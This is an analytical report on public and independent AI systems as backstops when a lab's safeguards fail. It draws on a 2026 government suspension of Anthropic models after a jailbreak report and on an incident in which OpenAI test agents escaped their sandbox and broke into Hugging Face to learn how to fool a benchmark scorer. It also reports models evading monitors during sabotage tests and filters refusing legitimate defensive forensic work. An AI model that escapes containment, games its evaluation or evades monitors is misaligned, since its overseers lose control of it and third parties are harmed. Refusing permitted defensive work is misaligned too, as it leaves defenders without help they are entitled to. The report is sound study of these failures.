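# Public and independent AI systems as a backstop when one lab's safeguards fail

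## What a backstop for AI is, and what it must survive

An AI backstop is a system that stands ready to take over essential functions when the usual AI system fails or its operator withdraws it. The usual system tends to belong to one of a few frontier labs, the companies that develop models at or near the highest capability available. Each lab has safeguards to keep its models from causing harm, ranging from the refusals a model learns in training to the security of the servers. A safeguard fails when it does not prevent the harm it was meant to prevent, or when it blocks legitimate work.

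Some people propose that publicly run AI systems, or at least systems independent of the lab whose safeguards failed, should serve as a backstop. Advocates of public AI have argued for part of this idea, and a scholar of telecommunications networks has argued for another part. The engineers who cleaned up after an intrusion in July 2026 reached a similar idea through that work.

### How a hosted model reaches its users

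Most people who use a frontier model don't have a copy of it. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights, which the lab keeps on servers it owns or rents. Apps and other companies' software send requests to those servers, where the lab runs the model to produce an answer (a step called inference) and sends the answer back. So the lab can screen every request, and it can switch the model off for everybody at once. If the lab switches it off, a bank that has built its work around the model has no copy to fall back on.

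Safeguards sit at several points along this path, starting with training. Labs train their models to refuse certain requests, then measure how well the refusals hold up against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Even on those tests, Astra failed to refuse about one request in twelve.

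Filters back up the model's refusals. They are separate classifiers that scan for signs of misuse, and some of OpenAI's read the model's internal activity as well as its text. Monitoring covers a longer period. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company requires customer data for its Fable 5 model to be kept for 30 days so that it can research and counter jailbreaks. OpenAI's monitors also read the model's written-out reasoning and can halt a task midway, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade them when testers instructed it to carry out sabotage.

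Other safeguards apply before any customer uses the model. Containment means testing a model in a sealed-off environment with tight network controls. Securing the weights includes encrypting the saved copies, because a thief who has the weights can run the model without the lab's filters and monitors. Company policy sets what level of capability triggers extra controls, who may use the riskiest functions and when training has to stop. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own rules, delayed parts of the model's development, and planned to open the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first.

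Labs stack these measures because they expect each one to fail sometimes. This approach is called defence in depth, and Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* compares it to a row of Swiss cheese slices whose holes do not line up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in a November 2025 update from a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at about half when they get ten attempts. Newer models resist better, by their makers' measurements, but Anthropic suspects that no provider can achieve perfect jailbreak resistance at present. It wrote this while defending a product that it had just had to switch off, so it had reason to lower expectations, but the panel's figure supports its view. Anyone who depends on a hosted model should assume that its safeguards will fail at some point.

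### Three results of a failure, and what a backstop could do about each

Harm from a failed safeguard sometimes spreads beyond the lab. In July 2026 models that OpenAI was testing gained access to the internet and, by OpenAI's account, broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find material for cheating on the test. A second AI system could help defenders by reading logs, tracing the intruder's path and drafting patches. It could also let someone other than the lab check the failed system. In *Into the next generation of digital protection* (2025), Eli Noam, an economist at Columbia University, argues that a technology for controlling AI must be "totally independent from the systems that it must control" to do the job securely. He was writing about the handover from machine to human control, but the principle also applies to outside checking. In practice,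 though, the lab holds the logs and the weights, so an outside system can examine only what the lab hands over.

In other cases the model becomes unavailable. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers in June 2026 after a US government directive. A backstop then has to keep services running, but it need not match the lost model. A weaker system that can still route emergency calls or process benefit claims meets most of the need, as long as someone has worked out in advance which functions are essential.

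In the last case, the safeguards work as designed but stop the people who are repairing the damage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that hosted models refused to analyse the attack data, so the company used a model it could run itself. OpenAI concedes that its extra checks can stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. Here a backstop means a tool that responders can use. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models, which makes sense because a model that will analyse exploit code for a responder will also do so for an attacker. The labs' own remedy is vetted-access programmes such as OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, which opens advanced cyber functions to approved defenders. That may well be enough, as long as the lab's model is still running and the lab is not itself the source of the problem.

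These jobs have conflicting requirements. A replacement that copied the lab's filters would keep the bank's customer service running but be useless to the forensic team, and removing the filters to help that team would create a new hazard for everyone else. It seems to follow that the backstop would have to be more than one system, or one system with very different rules for different users, though no source cited here draws that conclusion.

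A backstop can only shorten the aftermath of a failure and limit how far the damage spreads. It cannot undo harm already done. Nobody can recall stolen data or copied model weights, and Hugging Face still had to revoke its credentials and rebuild the machines that the intruder had reached.

### What "public" adds

The Public AI Network (2024), a group that campaigns for public AI, credits the phrase to the security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* (2024), Schneier asks for a "public option", a term from American health policy for a government service that competes with private ones. He compares it to public roads and the postal service, and wants it to be a counterbalance to corporate AI, not a replacement for it. His argument is mainly about democracy rather than emergencies, including who decides whether copyrighted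 works are used in training and how police forces may use a model. He mentions availability once, in a list of things that a public system could better guarantee.

The network's white paper, *Public AI*, sets three criteria for public AI. Public access means that essential capabilities are available to everyone, free or at cost. Public accountability means that the system puts public benefit first and that the public has ultimate control over it. The third criterion, permanent public goods, requires lasting funding and maintenance and protection against private capture. The network allows owners other than the state, and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, describes a family of arrangements in which the communities that produce and use AI resources govern them collectively.

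One passage of the white paper comes close to the backstop idea. The network argues that large models tend towards natural monopoly and that other businesses build on them, so outages can set off "cascading failures throughout society". A public option, it argues, would provide a dependable floor. But the same sentence also lists price swings and declining quality, and the paper does not discuss how anyone would switch over in a crisis. Its 2024 list of existing projects gives "None, Yet" for full-service public AI utilities.

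Of the criteria, permanence helps a backstop a great deal, because a reserve system that nobody funds between emergencies will be out of date when one comes. Accountability could make a backstop less useful, because the network expects public systems to have their own guardrails against high-risk tasks such as disinformation. If a public operator applied the same caution to cyberattacks, its model might refuse a forensic team's requests, just as the commercial models did.

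### Independent, sovereign, open-weight, fully open

An independent system is one that neither the failing lab nor the cause of its failure can disable. The second condition is harder to meet, and whether a system meets it depends on the cause. A rival lab's hosted model is a good substitute if the first lab's problem is a bug, but a poor one if both labs filter out the same requests. Hugging Face met refusals from more than one provider. Reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several supposedly separate systems at once.

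Sovereign AI is AI capacity that a state controls within its own jurisdiction. It may still run on foreign chips, and the term does not imply that citizens have a say. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. The makers of a fully open model also publish the training code and either publish or document the training data, which lets outsiders study what went into the model.

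Real systems often have some of these properties but not others. GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face turned to, is open-weight. According to Forkast, the Chinese company Zhipu AI released it in June 2026 under the permissive MIT licence. It is not public, because the company is not accountable to any public for it. When run on Hugging Face's own machines, it was independent of the hosted models that had refused the work. But it gave no government sovereign capacity, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) drew attention to its Chinese origin.

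Falcon, from a government-funded institute in Abu Dhabi, has a good claim to be sovereign. The Public AI Network also counts it as public, though it is far from clear how residents there exercise ultimate control over it. The network also lists the Swedish model GPT-SW3, which is weaker on independence. The network reports that builders of public models who lack public computing power have to release their work openly to reach anyone, and then depend on outside funding while hosting companies profit. If people can reach a public model only through a commercial host, they lose access to it when that host goes down.

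BigScience is a good example of full openness. This research collaboration trained openly licensed language models on supercomputer time from public grants, published its code and documented its data. But it was a workshop with an end date, so it lacked the permanence that the network asks for.

An open-weight model is attractive as a backstop because no company can switch it off, but this also makes it hard to police. According to a summary by the IISD, a policy institute, the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* found that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models.

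### Hot, warm and cold standby

How fast a backstop can take over depends on how much of it exists beforehand. Disaster planners have long sorted reserve sites this way. The US health agency CMS defines a hot site as one with the equipment, backup data and staff to carry on essential functions. A warm site has some of these but needs more people, equipment or software before it can start. A cold site has little beyond space and power. The Missouri Office of Administration adds a mirrored site, the only kind in its planning table that needs no set-up time.

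For AI models, the same labels describe a higher level of readiness. A replacement on hot standby already carries traffic, so it is closer to Missouri's mirrored site than to its hot site.

| Standby level for an AI model | What exists before the failure | Nearest site type in Missouri's table | Cost | Set-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | A second model that already handles some of the requests | Mirrored | High | None |
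| Warm | A model that engineers have installed and tested, then left idle | Hot | Medium to high | Short |
| Cold | Stored weights and a written plan | Cold | Low | Long |

Missouri rated ordinary computer facilities, so the last two columns are only a rough guide for AI. Cold standby for AI could be slower than the table suggests, because it depends on finding enough specialised chips when others may be looking for them too. After its own incident, Hugging Face advised having a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident", which amounts to warm standby.

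As well as speed and a working model, a backstop needs a rule about whom to serve first. Noam recounts a 2023 outage at Cloudflare, an internet services company, in which too many services came back online together and overwhelmed the systems connected to them. Engineers call this a thundering herd. A small public model that suddenly inherited a frontier lab's customers would face the same problem.

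### Why governments might have to pay for it

Noam's paper makes the economic case for a backstop. As transmission networks became more reliable, he argues, the weak point moved up to the software that controls them, and increasingly to AI that coordinates other AI. If that top layer breaks, much of society stops. Companies can buy some protection, such as by spreading their work across several cloud providers, as Netflix and HSBC do. Noam expects them to buy too little because they cannot quantify the remaining risk, no insurer will cover it, and suppliers that accept no liability for their customers' losses have little reason to prevent them. Delta Air Lines' chief executive estimated that a faulty 2024 software update from the security company CrowdStrike cost the airline $500 million.

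Noam therefore calls AI resiliency a public responsibility. Governments could require redundancy and recovery plans from essential AI providers, set standards so that different AI systems can help each other in a crisis, and run war games. They could provide "backups to AI platforms", modelled on national defence networks and data centres. Noam gives this proposal one line in a long list and does not say what such a backup would run or who would operate it. Most of his cases come from ordinary computing, so the incentives he describes probably apply to AI better than his figures do. He also does not explain how to tell useful redundancy from wasteful duplication.

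His list of what can go wrong covers hardware or power breakdowns, natural disasters, human error, software defects and hostile attacks. It leaves out the case where a model and its servers work but the model goes offline because of a government order. That happened in June 2026, less than a year and a half after the paper came out.

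## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same model and differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 went to the general public with what the company called its strongest safeguards to date. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports around 50 such partners.

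At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order was an export control, which Washington had mostly used to restrict sales of advanced chips. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, calls it the first known use of that power against a particular frontier model. Anthropic, which had no warning and no end date for the order, disabled both models for every customer.

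On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nearly three weeks after its withdrawal. Customers who bought it through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds waited a little longer.

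### Why an order about foreigners cut off Americans too

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Blocking users by country would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff.

Identity checks at login might have helped somewhat, and The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why* raised the possibility that users would have to prove their citizenship. But a lot of traffic comes from other companies' software and never passes through a personal login. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers warned that the controls could apply to companies' internal tools and autonomous agents if a foreign employee or contractor was using them.

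Amazon's cloud service, which resells Anthropic's models, confirmed that it had withdrawn Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in all its regions at Anthropic's request. So a customer who had arranged to buy Fable 5 from two sellers would have lost it from both. Such an arrangement protects against an outage at one seller, but not against an order that applies to the model itself.

### The alleged jailbreak

The order gave no details of the threat, so the government's reasons are known mostly from press reports and officials' remarks. Bove reports a fear that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the administration was worried about military and intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere. On the day the controls were lifted, the director of the CIA compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons.

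The worry makes sense because Fable 5 without its safeguards is more or less Mythos 5. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A broad enough jailbreak would have given anyone with an account capabilities Anthropic had reserved for a few dozen vetted organisations.

Anthropic replied that this jailbreak was nowhere near broad enough. Early coverage, such as *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026), suggested that officials had found the bypass themselves. Anthropic later traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, in which Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same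 vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Kimi comes from a Chinese company, so if these results are right, taking Fable 5 offline did not keep this capability out of China.

Anthropic also explained why the bypass looked worse than it was. Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A user who gets past the classifiers therefore first reaches requests that were unlikely to do harm, such as routine defensive work, and must get much further to reach the dangerous ones. Anthropic says that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June fell within this margin. It distinguishes them from a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour.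 Nobody had found one by then, although the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch.

Anthropic ran these tests itself while negotiating to get its product back. Its first statement, on the evening of the order, described minor, previously known vulnerabilities and did not mention exploit code. Still, its account has some support within the government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the same Commerce Department that issued the order, tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that the center's researchers found them "extraordinarily strong". If that judgment included the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the finding justified an immediate cutoff.

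The comparison with weaker models covers only what one bypass produced, and officials may have worried more about what the next one could produce. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks. On the available evidence, the company has the stronger argument about this finding, but the government's more general fear remains reasonable.

### The terms of the return

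Sobhan reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in a letter to Anthropic that Reuters saw, tied the lifting of the controls to Anthropic's promises to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for Fable, Mythos and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that his department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

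Anthropic has also publicly promised to give government testers early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, along with some of its technical staff and a share of its computing power. It is drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores each jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attacker needs and how easily others could find it. The Amazon finding would presumably have scored low on the first criterion, given what the weaker models could do. The scale is meant to help governments judge when to act, but so far no government has to use it.

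The technical fix was a new classifier that, by Anthropic's measurement, blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so the restored Fable 5 was slightly less useful to programmers.

When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. This is a small-scale hot standby, but both models belong to Anthropic, so it helps only when the problem is confined to the stronger model.

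Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded from the episode that the US has no set process for approving frontier models. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out how it would do so. Until there is one, a bank or hospital whose plans depend on Fable 5 has to allow for another order without notice.

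### What users lost and what they still had

In June 2026 users lost the best model, which is very different from losing AI service. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, remained available, as did its rivals' models, so customers could go back to whatever they had been using the week before.

Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but its withdrawal did not cause chaos, because people had had the model for only three days. Yasmine Abdillahi, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, notes that few institutions had come to depend on either model in their operations. This was partly luck, since the same order six months later would have hit companies that had rewritten their software around Fable 5, retrained their staff on it and perhaps stopped testing anything else.

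The suspension probably caused some customers trouble that weekend. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers singled out companies whose software automatically adopts the latest model, which could have moved to Fable 5 without anyone deciding to. They advised these companies to search their systems for every name and routing rule that might still lead to a suspended model. Switching to Opus 4.8 kept systems running, but a company might first have to check that the substitute met its promises to customers, its rules on data and its industry's regulations. For example, a bank that has validated one model for assessing loans may not be able to switch to another immediately.

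The Glasswing partners had more to lose. They were using Mythos 5 to find and patch vulnerabilities before attackers found them, and by Anthropic's account no other model was as good at it. The company's own tests showed that a weaker model will find some of the same flaws, but the partners had joined the programme to find the ones that weaker models miss. The government seems to have recognised this, because it allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again four days before it lifted the controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes them as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Foreign partners had to wait, so in effect the government prioritised access during the emergency partly by nationality.

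Customers also couldn't count on switching to a rival's newest model. Around the same time, OpenAI limited its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the full public launch. For part of June, the most advanced new models from two competing labs were unavailable to the general public, for much the same reason. This caused little trouble because both companies still sold their older models.

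### A safeguard failure or a political cutoff?

The withdrawal resulted partly from a safeguard failure but mostly from a decision by officials. Fable 5 did something that its filters should have blocked, though Anthropic described the failure as minor. Officials could have responded differently, for example by giving Anthropic a week to train the new classifier.

There is good reason to suspect that politics influenced the choice. Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for certain purposes. Bove, citing Politico, adds that the administration had asked Anthropic to pull Fable 5 voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order and to enforce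 its rules transparently and fairly.

The request to OpenAI suggests that officials were not simply retaliating against Anthropic. If they were also holding back GPT-5.6, they had a wider concern about powerful new models. However, OpenAI received a request before a full launch, while Anthropic received an order after one. The government also lifted the controls once Anthropic had fixed the bypass and made its promises, which is consistent with a real security concern but also with a government that wanted more say over the company and got it. The public record doesn't show which motive mattered more.

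Customers lose access to a model just as fast whether the cause is a technical failure or a government order. The difference matters more for the design of a backstop, because a technical failure affects only the model that has it, while a government can extend an order to any other system within its reach.

### Would a public system have helped?

A public system would have made little difference to most people, because Fable 5's users already had Opus 4.8 as a substitute and would have gained only from something better. The Glasswing partners had the greatest need but would have been the hardest to serve, because they required a system that matched Mythos 5 and had equally few safeguards, the kind of system that had alarmed the government.

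An American public model of similar strength would have answered to the government that issued the order, which could have cut off its foreign users too. It might have served Americans better, because a public service that already checks users' identities, as a tax office does, could have removed foreigners and kept serving everyone else. But a private company could set up the same checks, so this is an argument for identity checks rather than for public ownership, and many people would object to showing a passport to use a chatbot.

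A public system in another country could have stayed outside the order if it did not run an American model. Abdillahi explains that US export controls generally depend on the technology and the company rather than the server's location. A government in Nairobi or Paris that hosted Fable 5 in its own data centre could still have lost access to it. This rules out one of the cheaper forms of sovereign AI, in which a state rents a foreign model and runs it on domestic hardware.

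The June 2026 order showed that the US government was prepared to use export controls on a model already in service, and that it could do so in an afternoon. The order did not cover all of Anthropic's models, or those of every American lab. An order that broad would make the strongest case for a public backstop, because users abroad would lose most of their AI service and even a mediocre local model would be very useful to them.

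### Reactions in Europe, Britain and Africa

European politicians mostly drew that wider lesson. Semafor relayed Politico's description of the order as a "kill switch" that had long seemed hypothetical, and reported that European leaders were united in calling for their own frontier models. One call came from a prominent figure on the French far right, so the idea appeals to people well beyond the usual campaigners for public technology.

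European companies reacted much less strongly. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* quotes several researchers saying that most firms still choose AI suppliers on performance and price, which usually leads them to American ones. The German software company SAP argued in June that fully localised infrastructure "may be neither feasible nor desirable". Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe sees more concern in some cases, such as firms with valuable trade secrets. He also mentions the usual reply to the companies' objection, that European suppliers will stay behind until someone buys enough from them to let them grow.

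Many large firms use AI models from several suppliers. Siemens uses the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as well as several American and European ones, and Renault has worked with Google, Microsoft, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. This gives them a kind of private backstop, with which they could easily have coped with the June order. Having suppliers in several countries would also give some protection against an order to all American labs, which having three American suppliers would not. Smaller firms and public bodies may find it harder to keep so many models tested and ready.

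In Britain, the crossbench peer Beeban Kidron asked the government whether reliance on American companies in health, education and security had become a critical vulnerability. Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, did not directly address the security question, according to Computer Weekly. She spoke instead of building strength in key parts of the supply chain, so that Britain has technologies that others cannot do without. That bargaining power could make a cutoff less likely, but it wouldn't keep a hospital's software running during one. The analyst firm Gartner advised companies to design their systems so that they can swap one model for another.

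Abdillahi's article is about African governments, which learned of the order from the news. They have less to fall back on than the Europeans, with limited capital, a small research base and almost no AI infrastructure of their own. She compares the situation to the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption and foreign customers ended up with deliberately weakened products. She suggests something similar could happen with AI if Washington turns the June order into a standing policy and keeps the full models for domestic use.

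She goes through the remedies and finds a drawback in each. Local hosting is still subject to American law. Chinese suppliers are often cheaper, but buying from them replaces one foreign dependence with another. Shared African infrastructure would help most in the long run but could take five to ten years to build. For now she recommends that African states negotiate as a bloc for a say in decisions about access, since no other remedy works fast enough. Her point is a fair objection to treating a public system as the answer to the next emergency. A country without computing power or a trained team cannot build a backstop within a few weeks of losing its supplier, and a promise of notice before a cutoff might help it more in the meantime.

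### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

Three months later OpenAI paused work on its own most capable models, this time without a government order. On 20 September an agent in a training run reached the live internet when it should have had access only to a stored copy of the web. OpenAI ended the run, and IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that it then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for those models. Tool use means running code, searching or operating other software, rather than only writing text. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) adds that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing separate incidents in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer.

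Paying customers don't seem to have been affected, although the wording about inference could be read to include them, since they also use tools. Press reports of the pause mention no interruption of service, and when OpenAI restarted, it said it was resuming reinforcement learning, a form of training, and "internal inference". It had paused once before, after the intrusion at Hugging Face in July, and Fortune (2026) reported then that work on customer-facing products continued.

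OpenAI ended its September pause in frontier training on 1 October, after 11 days by its own count, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the original incident to 2 September, but an 11-day pause would have begun on 20 September. OpenAI now bars internet access during frontier training and has repaired weaknesses that its own test agents found. It announced the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so an outside operator keeping a backup ready would not have known for three weeks that the pause was over.

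By most standards OpenAI had the more serious safeguard failure. A model escaped an environment that was supposed to contain it, and OpenAI admitted that its safety case had assumed this could not happen. Yet OpenAI's customers apparently noticed nothing, while Anthropic's customers lost their best model for nearly three weeks because of a narrow jailbreak whose results weaker models could match. How much service people lose therefore depends less on how serious the failure is than on whether customers already have access to the affected model and who decides to stop it.

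OpenAI expects that it will have to pause again. If a future pause did extend to customers' tool use, customers could still ask the model questions, but the agents that handle their orders or maintain their software would stop. For a business that relies on those agents, this would be much closer to losing AI service altogether than anything that happened in June.

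## The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026

In June 2026, customers lost a model that most of them could do without. A month later, during the intrusion at Hugging Face, the hosted models were running normally but refused much of the emergency work. The company's engineers did that work with a model on their own machines instead, which amounted to an unplanned trial of an independent replacement.

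### The attack and how Hugging Face found it

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. OpenAI (2026) explained that it ran the test without the classifiers that guard its commercial products, to see the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The models found an unknown flaw in the only software connecting this environment to the outside, and eventually reached the internet. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, dates the first escape attempts to around 9 July and the attack on Hugging Face, which no human directed, to 11–13 July.

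Both companies at first believed that the agents were after the test's answers. But METR and Redwood Research, which studied the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's request, found that the agents could already produce answers and broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

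The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later count of about 17,600 recovered actions.

Hugging Face's engineers caught the intrusion with AI tools of their own. Language models sorted the platform's security alerts, and the system raised the alarm when several signals appeared connected. Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, a security training institute, notes that none of the agents' early probes looked serious enough on its own to trigger a response. The agents still had a weekend to move between several clusters of machines. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones page an engineer within minutes on any day of the week.

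### From the hosted models to GLM-5.2

The team then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. The engineers needed a timeline, a list of the credentials the agents had touched, and a way to separate real damage from decoys.

Hugging Face first sent the material to frontier models through commercial interfaces, and the providers' filters blocked it. Its first disclosure referred to providers in the plural but named none. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later named Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which had "refused a large part of that work". Some of the work may therefore have got through, and both named models come from one lab. The case is good evidence that one lab's filters can lock out a defender, but weaker evidence that every lab's filters would have.

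The timing may have made things worse, because Hugging Face needed Fable 5 about two weeks after the model had returned with its stricter classifier. The automatic switch to Opus 4.8 is little help to a forensic team, because Opus models also have cyber filters, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*.

The engineers switched to GLM-5.2, then about a month old, and ran it on Hugging Face's own hardware as a set of agents that worked through the whole log. Some early coverage, such as *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), also credits GLM-5.2 with detecting the attack, but Hugging Face's disclosure mentions it only for the analysis afterwards.

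Hugging Face says the analysis took hours, when such work would usually take days. This is plausible, but it rests on the company's word and a comparison with a general expectation, not with a second analysis of the same log. In its disclosure, the company doesn't say how often GLM-5.2 misread an event or estimate how much time it lost to the refusals.

The log would have been easy to misread. Lee describes it as full of the agents' monologues and of benchmark code that looked like rootkits, hidden programs that intruders leave to keep control of a machine. The team read the log quickly but could not tell the fake rootkits from real ones, so it still had to do the slow work of rebuilding about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

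### Two failures at two companies

OpenAI's test environment did not contain the models, and its monitoring did not alert anyone in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs of models breaking out of their test environments.

Forlini takes the dates of the discovery from OpenAI's own report. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. An internal alert went off on 19 July, OpenAI found evidence against its agents on 20 July, and it said so publicly on 21 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

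The victim of an attack has to be able to start the backstop. OpenAI did not know about the attack until almost a week after it ended, so a backstop that waited for notice from OpenAI would have started when Hugging Face's repairs were well under way.

The refusals were unrelated to OpenAI's mistake. They came from an independent company whose filters were working more or less as intended. If a criminal gang had broken in by the same methods, the log would have looked much the same, and the filters would probably have blocked that log too. A better test environment at OpenAI would have prevented this attack, but it would not help the victims of other intruders.

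### Why the filters could not tell a defender from an attacker

Suppose an engineer at Hugging Face pastes in a command from the log and asks what it does and why it failed. An attacker whose break-in has stalled might paste in the same command and ask the same question. A filter that looks only at the text must treat both people alike, however accurately it reads the text. The provider can only decide how many defenders it will turn away to stop an attacker, and when the text contains working attack code, it has good reason to turn away many.

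Adding "I am an incident responder" to the request doesn't help, since an attacker can type that too. The provider needs information from outside the conversation, such as who holds the account and whether the logs came from machines the account holder controls.

OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the refusal reflected limits on what the provider could check, rather than on what the model could do. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops technology for controlling access to data, proposes that requests carry verifiable proof of the sender's identity, the origin of the logs and the purpose of the work, so that a provider could grant a narrow exception.

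OpenMined wants to build such systems, so it has a stake in the answer, but the reasoning is sound. In practice, though, an intruder may have stolen the means of proof. The agents at Hugging Face harvested cloud and cluster credentials. An intruder who also got a company's log-signing keys could pose as that company, so the proof would have to come from somewhere the intruder had not reached.

Hugging Face sent the providers its feedback but did not ask them to drop their filters. Forlini reports that David Sacks, who had been the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, went further and saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble.

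Sacks is partly right. A filter on one model stops very little if attackers can download another that is just as good. But the filters on Fable 5 restrict use of the abilities of Mythos 5, which attackers can't simply download. The July attack also didn't show that such filters fail to stop attackers, because OpenAI had left its own filters off for the test. Hugging Face had suspected a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one.

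### What Hugging Face had and what it lacked

GLM-5.2 worked as a replacement because its weights were free to download, Hugging Face already had enough specialised chips to run it, and the company's staff could build agents around an unfamiliar model during an emergency. Running the model in house also meant that no attack data or credentials from the log left the company.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". He also worried that a provider might flag a defender's account during an incident. His business depends on open models, so he has an interest in praising them, but any security team with passwords in its logs has reason to want the same independence from providers.

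Most organisations are much worse placed. A hospital may have neither the chips nor the staff to run a large model. One commenter on the disclosure asked whether a far smaller model would be enough for companies with little hardware, and another replied that four small machines could run GLM-5.2 itself. That reply was anonymous, so it is a poor basis for buying equipment. A hospital would have to test a smaller model on its own logs to see whether it was good enough.

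Keeping the replacement model in house also carries a risk. Hugging Face still had enough working machines to run GLM-5.2 while it cleaned the others, but an intruder who locked or wiped everything would have disabled the replacement too. Forlini reports that the security company Sysdig has found ransomware that targets trained AI models on company networks. A copy of the weights stored offline would survive such an attack, but the company would still need working machines to run it on.

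Hugging Face also had no model vetted for the job in advance, which is why it advises others to have one. Lee is blunter: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." He helped to write an industry post-mortem of the incident and tells readers to discount his enthusiasm for that reason. Neither he nor Hugging Face says what the vetting should involve. One possible test, based on the July log, is to plant harmless code that resembles a rootkit in an old log and count how often the model reports it as real.

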